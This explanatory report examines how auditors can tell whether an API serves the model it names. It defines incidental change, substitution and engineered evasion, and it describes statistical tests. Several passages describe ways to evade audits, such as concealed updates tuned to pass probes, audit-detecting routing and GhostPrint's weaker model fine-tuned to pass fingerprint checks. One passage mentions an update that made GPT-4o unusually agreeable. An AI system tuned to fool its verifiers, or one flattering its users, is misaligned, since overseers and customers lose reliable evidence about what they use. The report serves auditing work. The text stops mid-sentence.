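# Engineered evasion, incidental change and model substitution in language models served through an API

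## What does a model name on an API refer to?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people and companies that build on one don't have a copy of it. They send requests over the internet to an application programming interface (API) run by a provider, either the model's developer or another company that hosts it. Each request includes the model's public name, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` or `claude-opus-5`. Researchers and auditors use these names to identify the models they report on, and customers choose and pay for models by name.

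The system behind a model name can change while the name stays the same. A provider may make routine updates, answer with a different model from the one named, or tune a changed system so that the usual tests show no difference. A verifier, meaning anyone who needs to know whether the system now served is the one described, tested or paid for, can read the name but cannot inspect the system.

### One request, from name to text

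To send the message "Hello!" to an OpenAI model, a developer must submit a request containing a model name and a list of messages, according to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's API endpoints. The developer can also add standing instructions, cap the length of the answer, and choose decoding settings, which control how the software picks each word.

The provider's software first has to match the model name to a server. The name may be an alias for another name, and there are usually many servers behind that, perhaps in several regions and with different chips. A router picks one. The server then assembles the full input, which can include a system prompt (standing instructions from the provider or the developer) and passages fetched by a retrieval component. It runs this input through the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, which people usually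 mean by "the model". Decoding software turns the output into text. Filters may screen the request or the answer, and may cut or block it.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) defines a configuration as everything that could materially affect the behaviour under evaluation: weights, system prompts, retrieval, tools, filters, decoding settings, serving code, hardware and routing.

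The caller sees very little of this. Besides the text, OpenAI returns a model name, the reason the text stopped (including a code for content that a filter removed), a count of the tokens used, and the service tier (a class of price and speed), which may differ from the one the caller requested. Some models also return log probabilities, explained below. The caller cannot check the weights, read a system prompt that the provider added, or find out which chip ran the model. The provider's software fills in the model name in the response, so the name is not independent evidence of what ran.

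### Tokens, temperature and log probabilities

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random in accordance with them, appends it to the text and starts again. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write the probability of drawing token $i$ as

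$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the token's logit and $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ the software uses the model's probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens, and as $T$ approaches zero the software always takes the top one, a practice known as greedy decoding. A log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at $T=1$. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely tokens.

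OpenAI prints a sample response to "Hello!" in which the first token, "Hello", has a logprob of −0.317 and the runner-up, "Hi", has −1.319. Those correspond to probabilities of 72.8% and 26.7%, with less than half a percent left for every other token. At a temperature of 0.5 the share of "Hello" would rise to about 88%. Now suppose that some small change to the model lowers the logit of "Hello" by 0.05 and leaves all the other logits alone. The softmax spreads the loss over the rest of the vocabulary:

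| First token | Probability before | Probability after | Logprob before | Logprob after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | 72.8% | 71.8% | −0.317 | −0.331 |
| Hi | 26.7% | 27.7% | −1.319 | −1.283 |
| All others | 0.4% | 0.5% | | |

How easily a caller can detect this change depends on the decoding settings and whether the API returns logprobs. With greedy decoding, both versions print "Hello" every time. A caller who samples at temperature 1 and counts the greetings would need roughly 31,000 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the one-percentage-point shift, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Real tests do better by pooling many tokens and prompts. If the API returns logprobs, the shift is visible in the first response.

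Logprobs vary between identical requests, so a single comparison does not settle whether two responses came from the same model. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, and the logprobs fluctuated around an average. This happens partly because servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch affect how the calculations are rounded. Successive requests also tend to run on different processors. For the same reasons, greedy decoding does not guarantee identical text, and Anthropic has warned developers that results at temperature 0 are not fully deterministic. A verifier who uses logprobs therefore has to compare averages and allow for noise.

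Many verifiers have no logprobs to compare. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned logprobs, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Callers also have less control over decoding than before. LiteLLM, which makes software for calling many APIs, reports that OpenAI rejects requests that set a temperature for GPT-6 Astra. Requests that set one for Claude Sonnet 5 go through, but according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* the setting has no effect and the caller gets no warning.

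Small shifts often come from quantization, which means storing or computing a model's numbers at lower precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a provider that quantizes can serve it on fewer chips. Quantization also introduces a rounding error in nearly every weight. These errors pass through the calculation and shift all the logits, some up and some down. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat quantization as a change in the model's output distribution, which is the probability of each possible answer to each prompt. They note that a quantized model may also be less capable than the one the user meant to call.

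### Aliases, snapshots and commit hashes

Providers tie some names to a particular model more firmly than others. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to a different model. According to OpenAI's model page *GPT-5.6 Sol*, requests for `gpt-5.6` go to `gpt-5.6-sol`. The August 6, 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* records a new snapshot behind `chat-latest`, so anyone who called that name before and after the update reached two different models with the same code.

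A snapshot is a name that the provider promises to keep attached to one version. Many snapshot names contain a date, as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` does, but the form of a name no longer reliably shows whether it is a snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, the undated `gpt-6-astra`. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes a change of convention partway through the Claude series. The older `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot.

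A snapshot does not necessarily hold the whole configuration fixed. Anthropic promises not to update "the weights or configuration" behind an existing model ID, but adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Ristea and Mavroudis count those components as part of the configuration, so by their definition the configuration can change without Anthropic breaking its promise.

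Software engineers have a stronger kind of reference. Git, a system for tracking versions of source code, identifies each saved state of a project (a commit) by a hash, a string of characters computed from its content. Changing even one character in one file changes the hash. Anyone who has the files can recompute the hash and compare, so they don't have to trust whoever supplied them. Git also lets people assign names, such as branches, which are designed to move to newer commits, and tags, which by convention mark a fixed point such as a release, though a maintainer can move or delete them.

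An API alias behaves like a Git branch, and a snapshot name like a tag. Hosted models have no commonly used equivalent of the commit hash, because checking a hash requires the object itself and an API caller receives only its output. The closest equivalent has been OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`, a code returned with each answer to represent the backend configuration. Even when that code, the settings and the random seed all match, OpenAI says only that outputs will "mostly be identical". OpenAI has since deprecated the field, and Ristea and Mavroudis found that its value changed constantly even under dated names.

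### Resolution and referential stability

Ristea and Mavroudis put the difference between these kinds of name into two definitions. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of identifiers and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of possible configurations. A resolution is a mapping

$$r:\mathcal{I}\to\mathcal{S}\cup\{\bot\}$$

that takes each identifier to a configuration, or to $\bot$ if it leads nowhere. For a hosted model the result can depend on the circumstances of the request, such as its time, the user, the region or the account tier. They write $r(i;c)$ for the configuration that identifier $i$ reaches in circumstances $c$. Referential stability is then a property of an identifier, a resolution and a context $C$, which is a set of such circumstances:

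$$\text{stable}(r,i,C)\iff \text{there is one } s \text{ such that } r(i;c)=s \text{ for all } c\in C$$

An identifier is stable over a context if it always leads to the same configuration there. Suppose a provider serves a model under one name, at 16-bit precision to American customers and at 8-bit precision to European ones. The name is stable over the context "American customers this month" but unstable over "all customers this month". An auditor in New York could test the system carefully and report the results correctly, but a customer in Berlin couldn't be sure that the results apply to the system they use. Stability also depends on the mapping. If a second company hosts the same model under the same name, the name may be stable when resolved through one company and unstable when resolved through the other.

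Ristea and Mavroudis call a resolution unstable when an identifier leads to more than one "materially different" configuration, but they don't give a threshold for what is material. On a strict reading, a name's resolution is unstable whenever two requests run on different chips, which happens all the time and may change only the last digits of a logprob. A looser reading requires someone to decide which changes count, and a provider and a verifier may well disagree.

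In practice, the verifier never observes $s$ and has to infer $r(i;c)$ from answers, metadata and documentation. Because the answers are random, the inference has to be statistical.

### Testing whether two systems are the same

The standard tool is the two-sample test. In Gao and colleagues' version, the verifier collects one batch of answers from a reference and another from the API. The reference can be a trusted copy of the weights or the same API at an earlier date. The reference answers prompt $x$ with text $y$ with probability $P(y\mid x)$, and the API does so with probability $Q(y\mid x)$. The null hypothesis is that $P=Q$ on the prompts under test. The test rejects it if the two batches differ more than chance would readily explain.

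Such a test can go wrong in two ways. It can reject when nothing has changed, and the verifier fixes the rate of these false alarms in advance, often at 5%. It can also fail to reject when something has changed. The test's power is the probability that it catches a real difference, which depends on the size of the difference and how many answers the verifier collects. The false-alarm rate applies to each test separately. A verifier who ran one test an hour at 5% would flag a provider that changed nothing about 438 times a year, so continuous monitoring needs a much stricter threshold.

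Chauvin and colleagues use a permutation test, which needs few assumptions about how the noise behaves. Say the verifier collects ten one-token answers at each of two dates, with logprobs. For each token the verifier averages the logprob over the ten answers from each date, takes the absolute difference between the two averages, and then takes the mean of those differences over all $n$ tokens:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)}-\bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

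Noise alone makes $S$ larger than zero. To estimate how much larger, the verifier repeatedly shuffles the twenty answers together, splits them into two new groups of ten and recomputes $S$. If nothing changed between the dates, the labels "first date" and "second date" are arbitrary, and the original $S$ should be typical of the shuffled values. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an $S$ at least as large as the original. If 12 shuffles in 1,000 do, the p-value is 0.012, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate rejects the hypothesis that nothing changed. This is evidence of a difference but does not indicate its cause. Chauvin and colleagues deliberately do not try to distinguish new weights from, say, new hardware.

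Two systems can differ even when a test does not reject the hypothesis that they are the same. The first reason is that the test may have low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real difference. Gao and colleagues compared full-precision models with quantized and watermarked versions of themselves (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text). With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, their best test had a median power of 77.4%, so it missed a typical alteration more than a fifth of the time. It was much weaker against the mildest alteration, a conversion to the 16-bit format fp16.

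More answers will not always reveal a difference, because a test compares summaries of the answers and different distributions can have the same summary. Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about $10^{255}$ different texts of 50 tokens, too many for any sample to cover. A test based on exact repeats would eventually detect any difference, but a small sample may contain no repeats. The best test of Gao and colleagues instead counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and they acknowledge that this measure cannot separate every pair of distributions. For example, if one system answers "A A" or "B B" and another answers "A B" or "B A", each with equal probability, both letters are equally common at each position in both systems. The measured distance is therefore zero, although the two systems never give the same answer.

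Finally, a test covers only the prompts that the verifier chose. Two systems can match on the 25 Wikipedia passages that Gao and colleagues used and still differ on requests for medical advice. A verifier who reports finding no change therefore has to state which prompts the test used and how large a change it would probably have caught.

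## What separates incidental change, substitution and engineered evasion?

Telling an incidental change from a substitution or engineered evasion requires knowing what the provider did, and sometimes why. Test results alone do not show why two systems differ or look alike.

### Routine change, context-dependent serving and concealed update

Ristea and Mavroudis start with routine changes, in which a provider retrains a model, edits a system prompt, tightens a filter or moves to new servers but keeps the public name. It may do this for maintenance, safety or capacity, without deceiving anyone. They count OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o as routine and non-malicious. The update made the model unusually agreeable, and OpenAI rolled it back within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had evaluated the model a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings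 still applied.

In context-dependent serving, one model name leads to different configurations for different users, regions or time periods. This happens when a provider rolls out a new version gradually, runs an A/B test, follows a country's law, or applies special rules to some accounts. Ristea and Mavroudis put third-party hosts in the same non-adversarial group, even hosts that serve a quantized or substituted model while claiming it is equivalent to the original. Such a host may or may not be acting in bad faith.

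In their adversarial case, the concealed update, a provider changes the configuration and tries to escape detection. It tunes the new configuration to answer consistently with the old one on the probes (test requests) that the provider expects a verifier to send. The provider therefore has to know or guess the verifier's methods. The definition doesn't specify how the new configuration behaves on other requests, where it could be worse, better or much the same.

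Ristea and Mavroudis distinguish a concealed update from a substitution because the provider classifies the new configuration as the same system and so, by its own account, has substituted nothing. For substitution they refer to Cai, Shi and colleagues' *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), where a provider advertises one model and "intentionally or unintentionally" uses another. The other model may be a smaller one from the same family, one from a different family, a quantized copy of the advertised model, or a fine-tuned copy, which has had some further training.

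The last item on that list is a problem because a model tuned to imitate its predecessor may well be a fine-tuned variant of it. Cai and colleagues would then call the concealed update a substitution, since they compare the model being served with what the provider advertised. Ristea and Mavroudis would not, because they go by how the provider classifies the model being served.

Earlier research on auditing simpler models studied a similar problem to the concealed update. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a platform whose model $h$ answers yes or no, and an auditor who wants to estimate some property $\mu$ of the model, such as a measure of fairness. The platform must give the same answer if a question is repeated, but it may switch to any other model $h'$ from a known class that agrees with $h$ on the set $S$ of questions asked so far. For example,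 after an auditor has tested a bank's model on 100 loan applications, the bank could replace it with one that decides those 100 in the same way and treats everybody else differently. The "$\mu$-diameter" is the largest change in $\mu$ that such a switch could cause. If the auditor can keep it small, the estimate will still be close to the true value after a switch.

A concealed update to a language model differs in two ways from the case covered by the 2024 framework. The model's answers are random, so the new system has to match the old one's distribution of answers, at least as far as the test can measure it. The definition of a concealed update also includes an intention to escape detection. The 2024 framework doesn't require intent, because the auditor guards against every model consistent with the earlier answers, whatever the platform's reasons for switching.

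### Three questions about a change

Incidental change, substitution and engineered evasion are defined by different criteria, so a single event can belong to two of these categories.

One question is what changed. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, a method for auditing companies that host models with public weights, write the provider's claim about its service as

$$C=(m,\nu,q,\phi,\mathcal{E})$$

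where $m$ is the model family, $\nu$ the version, $q$ the numerical precision, $\phi$ the decoding and serving settings, and $\mathcal{E}$ the conventions of the API, such as the format in which a model calls outside tools. A provider can depart from the claim in any of these respects, for every request or only for some.

The distinction also depends on whether the provider counts the result as the same system, which can be judged from its catalogue, prices, version records and announcements. A provider that sells two models under different names and at different prices evidently regards them as different, so it cannot call them the same system when it serves one to people who ordered the other.

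The remaining question is whether the provider engaged in evasion, which means deliberately making the new system resemble the old one so that a verifier's tests miss the change. The purpose matters because providers also seek resemblance for ordinary reasons, and an engineer who compares a new deployment with the old one and corrects the differences is doing good work. For example, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company serves Claude on Amazon, NVIDIA and Google chips and holds them to "strict equivalence standards" so that users get the same quality from each.

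The word "incidental" comes from Ristea and Mavroudis, who write that in a concealed update "the indistinguishability is engineered rather than incidental". If a test can't distinguish an ordinary update from the old system, the likeness is a by-product. A planned and fully announced update is therefore an incidental change, even if the provider spent months preparing it. An unannounced update is also incidental if the provider made no effort to get the new version past a test.

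The table combines the answers. All the examples are invented.

| What changed | Provider counts the result as | No effort to pass tests | Deliberate effort to pass tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving setup, with the same weights | The same system | Incidental change: a provider moves a model to new chips, and its logprobs shift slightly. | Concealed update: a provider shortens its system prompt to save money and words it so that a customer's monthly test gives the old results. |
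| Serving setup, with the same weights | A different system | Substitution: a provider sells filtered and unfiltered editions under separate names, and a routing error gives buyers of the unfiltered edition the filtered one. | Substitution with evasion: the provider makes this switch on purpose and exempts an auditor's account. |
| Weights of the model | The same system | Incidental change: a developer retrains a model, announces the update and keeps the alias. | Concealed update: a developer retrains a model and tunes it to reproduce the old answers on a regulator's published test. |
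| Weights of the model | A different system | Substitution: a host lists 16-bit and 4-bit versions at different prices and serves the 4-bit version to everyone. | Substitution with evasion: the host tunes the 4-bit version to match the 16-bit one on a popular audit. |
| The whole model | The same system | Incidental change: a provider sells a service tier called "Standard", replaces the model behind it and posts a notice. | Concealed update: the provider replaces the model behind "Standard" and tunes the new one to pass its largest customer's acceptance test as the old one did. |
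| The whole model | A different system | Substitution: a reseller bills for a model with 70 billion weights and sends every request to one with 8 billion. | Substitution with evasion: the reseller trains the small model to give the large model's answers to well-known test questions. |

The size of a change does not determine whether it is incidental, a substitution or engineered evasion. A provider can replace the entire model behind "Standard" and, by its own account, have substituted nothing. It can also substitute one product for another without changing the weights.

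The terms also overlap. The reseller who bills for the large model and makes no effort to fool tests meets the definitions of both incidental change and substitution, even if the overcharging is deliberate. Substitution is the better term here because "incidental" would be misleading. Several of these can also happen at one endpoint. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a service that drifts over time, rotates configurations among its users, and also makes a concealed update.

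### Classifications by effect and by intent

Several other groups have published lists of what can go wrong with a hosted model. Some define the problem by its effect on the answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe the answers of a gateway as a mixture:

$$Q_\epsilon=(1-\epsilon)P+\epsilon R$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of answers from the advertised model, $R$ is the distribution from a cheaper one, and $\epsilon$ is the share of requests that the cheaper one answers. Service is honest at $\epsilon=0$, substitution occurs at $\epsilon=1$, and anything in between is "dilution", or partial substitution. Substitution and dilution can each result from misconfiguration, cost control or misrepresentation. Motive does affect the scope of the audit, however, which excludes changes to temperature, decoding or reasoning effort because a gateway that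 bills by the token makes no extra profit from them. A safety auditor would have little reason to accept that exclusion, since a higher temperature can make a rare harmful answer more common.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, use a word that suggests intent but define it by effect. They call a server "$\alpha$-dishonest" if

$$\Pr_{x}\left[\mathrm{Srv}(x)\neq \mathcal{M}_\theta(x)\right]\geq\alpha$$

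that is, if its output differs from that of the claimed model $\mathcal{M}_\theta$ on at least a share $\alpha$ of requests. They assume that a malicious server misbehaves on at least 10%. Nothing in the formula separates fraud from a fault. In August 2025 a bug at Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a much longer context window (the amount of text that a model can take in at once). The bug affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in load balancing had made it worse. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the formula taken literally would make Anthropic's servers dishonest for that hour.

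A classification by effect can also include practices that don't change the model. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) lists switching to a cheaper model alongside cutting prompts or answers short and misreporting the number of tokens used. A gateway that inflates the bill may still be serving the model it named, in which case none of the three terms applies.

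A verifier that infers the cause of a change from its effect can wrongly accuse a provider of substitution. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that a provider's system prompt can change the text of the answers enough for a test to reject the model's identity, even though the provider is serving the claimed model. The test has detected a real difference in configuration, but it is a mistake to call that difference a substitution.

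*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) presents a method for identifying models by their one-word answers. It assumes a provider that wants to cut costs without getting caught, and distinguishes three types by how they handle tests. An oblivious provider substitutes silently and does not inspect its traffic. A filtering provider recognises known test prompts and sends them to the genuine model. An emulating provider tries to reproduce the genuine model's distribution of answers. In the table's terms, the oblivious provider commits plain substitution and the other two add evasion. The scheme has no category for honest mistakes or ordinary updates, but Bruckner allows for them when reporting results. The paper describes unusual endpoints as statistical deviations rather than fraud, because updated weights, permitted quantization or caching could explain them.

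Bruckner argues that emulation "collapses into faithfulness", because a provider that matches a model's answers on arbitrary prompts might as well be running the model. This is plausible for complete imitation, but his definition of the emulating provider covers only prompts whose answers vary little, such as a request for a random colour. A model could match another on those and still write worse software. Concealing an update requires even less, because the new system has to match the old one only on the probes that the provider expects. Such limited imitation is possible in practice. In GhostPrint, an experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass audits that identify models by their answers.

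Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, also classifies by the operator's intent, but for models whose maker is unknown. One class of operator withholds its name and is otherwise truthful. Another falsifies the published specifications. A third, which Xi labels "A-mimic", serves a different model behind the advertised record, which amounts to substitution. The label most likely to confuse is "A-evasive", which refers to an operator that engineers a model not to reveal its origin. Xi's example is Ox Alpha, a model that appeared on OpenRouter on August 20, 2026 without a named maker. Users tried about 300 times to make it identify itself and got no credible answer. Six days later, the Chinese company Zhipu AI confirmed that it was its own GLM-5.3-Flash. Hiding a model's maker involves no likeness to an earlier system, so it is not engineered evasion in the sense used here.

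Wu and colleagues mix the two approaches. They arrange hosts in five classes that they call "increasingly adversarial":

| Class | What the host does |
|---|---|
| Operational deviation | Honestly serves the claimed weights, with different serving software or numerical routines |
| Undisclosed quantization | Serves a lower-precision version without making this clear |
| Intermittent fidelity degradation | Usually serves a close configuration and occasionally a badly altered one |
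| Substitution or metadata forgery | Serves another model or version, and may return the requested name anyway |
| Adaptive selective routing | Tries to recognise audits and gives them better treatment than other traffic |

This order doesn't really work as a scale of intent. It ranks intermittent degradation as more adversarial than secret quantization, but intermittent degradation is a pattern over time, and an honest host with one faulty server would fit it. By definition, only adaptive routing includes an effort to pass tests. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that text alone cannot prove which component changed or whether anyone intended the change. An auditor using their method can therefore measure how far a host deviates from the reference, but can't assign the host to a class on that evidence.

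### Undisclosed quantization

Researchers disagree most openly about how to classify a host that serves a model at lower precision without telling its customers. Cai and colleagues count this as substitution. Guo and colleagues list it separately, as "aggressive quantization", when the server uses a lower precision than it advertised, such as 8 bits instead of 16. They separate the two because, in their analysis, a different model shifts the logits systematically, whereas lower precision scatters them more widely around the values that an ideal calculation would give. Xi's protocol does not cover quantization, because it relies on published specifications and token counts, which quantization need not alter.

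What the provider advertised is the best guide to whether a change is incidental or a substitution. If the provider listed the model as 16-bit, the 8-bit version is a different product, and serving it is a substitution. If the provider listed only the model's name, it can count the 8-bit version as the same system, and the change is incidental. A verifier who tested the 16-bit original may still object, with good reason if the test results no longer hold for the 8-bit version.

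Whether there is also evasion depends on why the provider chose the precision. A provider is evading an auditor's test if it chose 8 bits because the test cannot detect the difference, but it is doing ordinary engineering if it chose 8 bits because its customers' tasks still work, even though the numbers it serves may be exactly the same in both cases.

### Rerouting under load

When a model is busy, a provider may send some requests to another version with spare capacity, perhaps one fine-tuned on different data. Cai and colleagues call this "potentially benign in intent" but still count it as substitution if the provider does not disclose it, because customers build on the model they asked for. In this report's terms, it is partial substitution without evasion, because the purpose of the switch is to keep the service running.

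Switching models is not substitution if the provider discloses which model answered, whether the switch is due to load or to the content of a request. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that look for signs of suspicious cyber activity in requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and route high-risk traffic to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. The API's request logs show which model responded. Anthropic offers a fallback in which a second model can answer a request that the first has declined, and the response names the model that answered. The disclosure helps only those who look at it, so a researcher whose program saves the text but discards the model name would still attribute the answers to the wrong model.

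Anthropic's misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests was a context-dependent incidental change. The company says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and it attributes the episode to the bug alone. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had reached the wrong kind of server was likely to reach it again with follow-up requests, while other users noticed nothing.

### Random mixing of two models

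Cai and colleagues treat randomly sending some requests to a cheaper model as a way to avoid detection, because the smaller that model's share of requests, the more closely the answers resemble those of the advertised model. But a gradual rollout, or an A/B test that sends a tenth of requests to a new version, produces the same kind of mixture.

When a provider diverts some requests to another model, its reason for choosing the share separates plain substitution from engineered evasion. Diverting a fixed 20% to save money is partial substitution, even though tests detect it less easily than a full replacement. If the provider chooses 20% because a known test would miss it, or diverts fewer requests when it suspects an audit, it adds engineered evasion to the substitution. An A/B test between two versions that the provider counts as the same system is incidental change.

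Mixing can also occur over time. Wu and colleagues divide a service into time windows and let $L_{r,b}$ be the divergence of host $r$ from the reference in window $b$. They then define two quantities:

$$A_r=\mathbb{E}_b[L_{r,b}],\qquad X_r(m)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le k\le m}L_{r,k}\Big]-A_r$$

$A_r$ is the average divergence, and $X_r(m)$ is the expected divergence of the worst of $m$ windows minus that average. Suppose a host is faithful in nine windows out of ten and has a divergence of 1 in the tenth, so its average is 0.1. A long task that spans ten independently drawn windows has a 65% chance of including at least one bad window, so the expected worst divergence is 0.65 and $X_r(10)$ is 0.55. Two hosts with the same average can therefore present very different risks to a customer. Neither quantity depends on whether the divergence comes from a faulty server or from cheating.

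### Withholding log probabilities

Cai and colleagues include limits on the information a provider returns among their attack scenarios. A provider that stops returning logprobs deprives verifiers of their most sensitive evidence. Four of the 11 providers the team surveyed in March 2025 returned no logprobs: AWS Bedrock, Nebius AI, Mistral and Anthropic.

Withholding logprobs is part of engineered evasion only when a provider has changed or substituted the system and removes the logprobs so that the remaining tests won't detect the difference. Withholding alone doesn't change the model, so it is neither incidental change nor substitution, and it doesn't show an intention to evade. Cai and colleagues give the example of several providers that removed or restricted a feature for adjusting logits after researchers had used it to reconstruct a model's full output distribution. The title of one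 paper they cite for this, *Stealing part of a production language model*, suggests a more obvious motive, which is to protect trade secrets.

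## How can a provider see no substitution where a verifier sees a different system?

A provider can retrain a model, keep its name and truthfully report that it has made no substitution. An auditor who tested the earlier version can also truthfully report that customers now receive a different system. They may agree on exactly what changed and still disagree, because the provider asks whether the two configurations belong to the same product, while the auditor asks whether a result obtained on one still holds for the other.

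### Two ways of grouping configurations

In effect, a provider keeps a catalogue: a function $n$ that assigns each configuration $s$ to a product name or to a release. Two configurations are the same to the provider if they fall under the same entry:

$$s\sim_P s'\iff n(s)=n(s')$$

A verifier starts from a claim $\varphi$ that is either true or false of any given configuration, such as "refuses at least 95% of the harmful requests on our list". Two configurations are the same to the verifier if the claim has the same truth value for both:

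$$s\sim_\varphi s'\iff \varphi(s)=\varphi(s')$$

The provider's and the verifier's definitions of "the same system" are both equivalence relations, so each sorts all the configurations into groups that don't overlap. The two disagree when one of the provider's groups includes configurations that the verifier puts in different groups. The provider can then switch between those configurations and see no substitution, while the verifier sees a different system. The opposite can happen if a provider sells one configuration under two names, because the catalogue then has two entries for what the verifier finds to be one system.

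Suppose a provider serves a model under the name `model-x`. An auditor sends it 1,000 harmful requests, counts 980 refusals, and certifies that it refuses at least 95% of them. A researcher saves the model's answers to 500 questions under greedy decoding, and will accept a system as the same only if it reproduces every answer word for word. Over the following year, the provider makes five changes, each on top of the last. The table compares each resulting configuration with the original.

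| Latest change | Refusals per 1,000 | Provider, by product name | Provider, by release | Refusal-rate auditor | Exact-replication researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hardware | 980 | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Lower precision | 971 | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| New system prompt | 934 | Same | Same | Different | Different |
| Further fine-tuning | 966 | Same | Same | Same | Different |
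| New weights | 982 | Same | Different | Same | Different |

The auditor's certificate fails under the new system prompt, although the weights are unchanged, and holds again after the provider replaces the entire model. So the size of an engineering change is a poor guide to whether a tested claim still holds after it. The provider has two criteria of its own, and they give different results for the new weights, which are a new release of the same product.

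The auditor's verdict of "same" is also narrow, because it compares only the number of harmful requests each model complied with. The original model complied with 20 and the new weights comply with 18, but these could be entirely different requests. An auditor who cared only about instructions for making explosives might judge the same two configurations to be different.

Many verifiers would rather use a tolerance than a fixed threshold, and call two configurations the same if their refusal rates differ by no more than one percentage point. That isn't an equivalence relation, because small differences add up. A verifier who compares each version only with its predecessor would approve a series with refusal rates of 98.0%, 97.2%, 96.4%, 95.6% and 94.8%, although the last is 3.2 points below the first and under the 95% floor. It is safer to compare each version with the one originally tested,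 or with saved answers from it if the provider has withdrawn it.

A provider decides what goes into its catalogue, so no test of a model's answers can refute how it classifies its models. A provider that conceals an update can therefore deny having substituted anything. But if it has publicly promised fixed weights behind a snapshot name, listing a fine-tuned version under that name breaks the promise, however similar the two versions are.

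### Bound and unbound claims

To say that a hosted model has some property is, on Ristea and Mavroudis's analysis, to assert two things. One is that somebody evaluated a configuration and found the property. The other is that people who use the model's name in a given context reach that same configuration. They call a claim $\varphi$ about the system with identifier $i$ "bound" for use in context $C$ if

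$$\text{stable}(r,i,C)\quad\text{and}\quad r(i)\neq\bot$$

A claim is bound if the name it uses refers to exactly one configuration throughout the context, and unbound otherwise. An unbound claim may be true of the system that somebody tested, but later users cannot reliably reach that system by its name.

This definition is stricter than the auditor in the example needs. Taken literally, it means the certificate became unbound when the provider installed new hardware, even though the refusal rate didn't change. One could relax the definition and count a claim as bound if it has the same truth value for every configuration behind the name. The relaxed version matches what the auditor cares about, but someone would have to repeat the test on each new configuration to check it, and verifiers want a stable name largely to avoid that repetition.

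Ristea and Mavroudis describe three uses of test results that suffer when claims are unbound. The first is replication. Suppose one research group reports that a certain kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safety training) works on a model, and another group queries the same name and finds that it doesn't. If the name always refers to the same model, either the original result was wrong or the two groups measured differently. If it doesn't, the model may also have changed between the tests, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, and neither group can rule that out. A successful replication is also weaker evidence, because it may be a result about a different system. Ristea and Mavroudis consider the problem most serious in research on misuse and on sensitive topics such as mental health, where independent replication is a central safeguard.

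Audits have the same weakness after release. A regulator that certifies a model wants the certificate to last until the model changes, so it must be able to check later whether the deployed system is the certified one. It can't tell from the name alone, so it can either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every answer as possibly coming from an uncertified system. Ristea and Mavroudis point to xAI's Grok, which according to reports in late December 2025 could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

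Government testing before release is a current example. The testers get early access to a model, and the public later gets a system with the same name. In between, the developer may fine-tune the model further, add filters or rewrite the system prompt, perhaps to fix problems the testers found. In that case the released system should differ from the tested one, and requiring an identical configuration would defeat the purpose of the testing. The testers need to know which of their findings still apply, and for that they need either a list of the changes or a second round of tests.

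The remaining use is to establish equivalence across hosts. Microsoft's Azure serves OpenAI's models, and many companies host models with public weights. A customer of one of these hosts would like to rely on evaluations of the original deployment, but the same name points to a different deployment at each company. The host may have compressed the model to save money, removed its safety training, biased its answers or made them longer. A shared name doesn't rule out any of these changes, so the customer needs separate evidence that the two deployments are equivalent.

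### Where researchers draw the line

Verifiers don't all use the same criterion either. The differences between them show up most clearly in how they treat quantization.

Cai and colleagues count a quantized copy as a substitute, and their formal test is stricter still. Its null hypothesis, labelled "Honest Provider", is that the API has the same distribution of answers as the advertised model on the user's prompts. They label any departure from this "Substitution Occurred". Taken literally, that would include a provider that serves exactly the right weights but adds a line to the system prompt.

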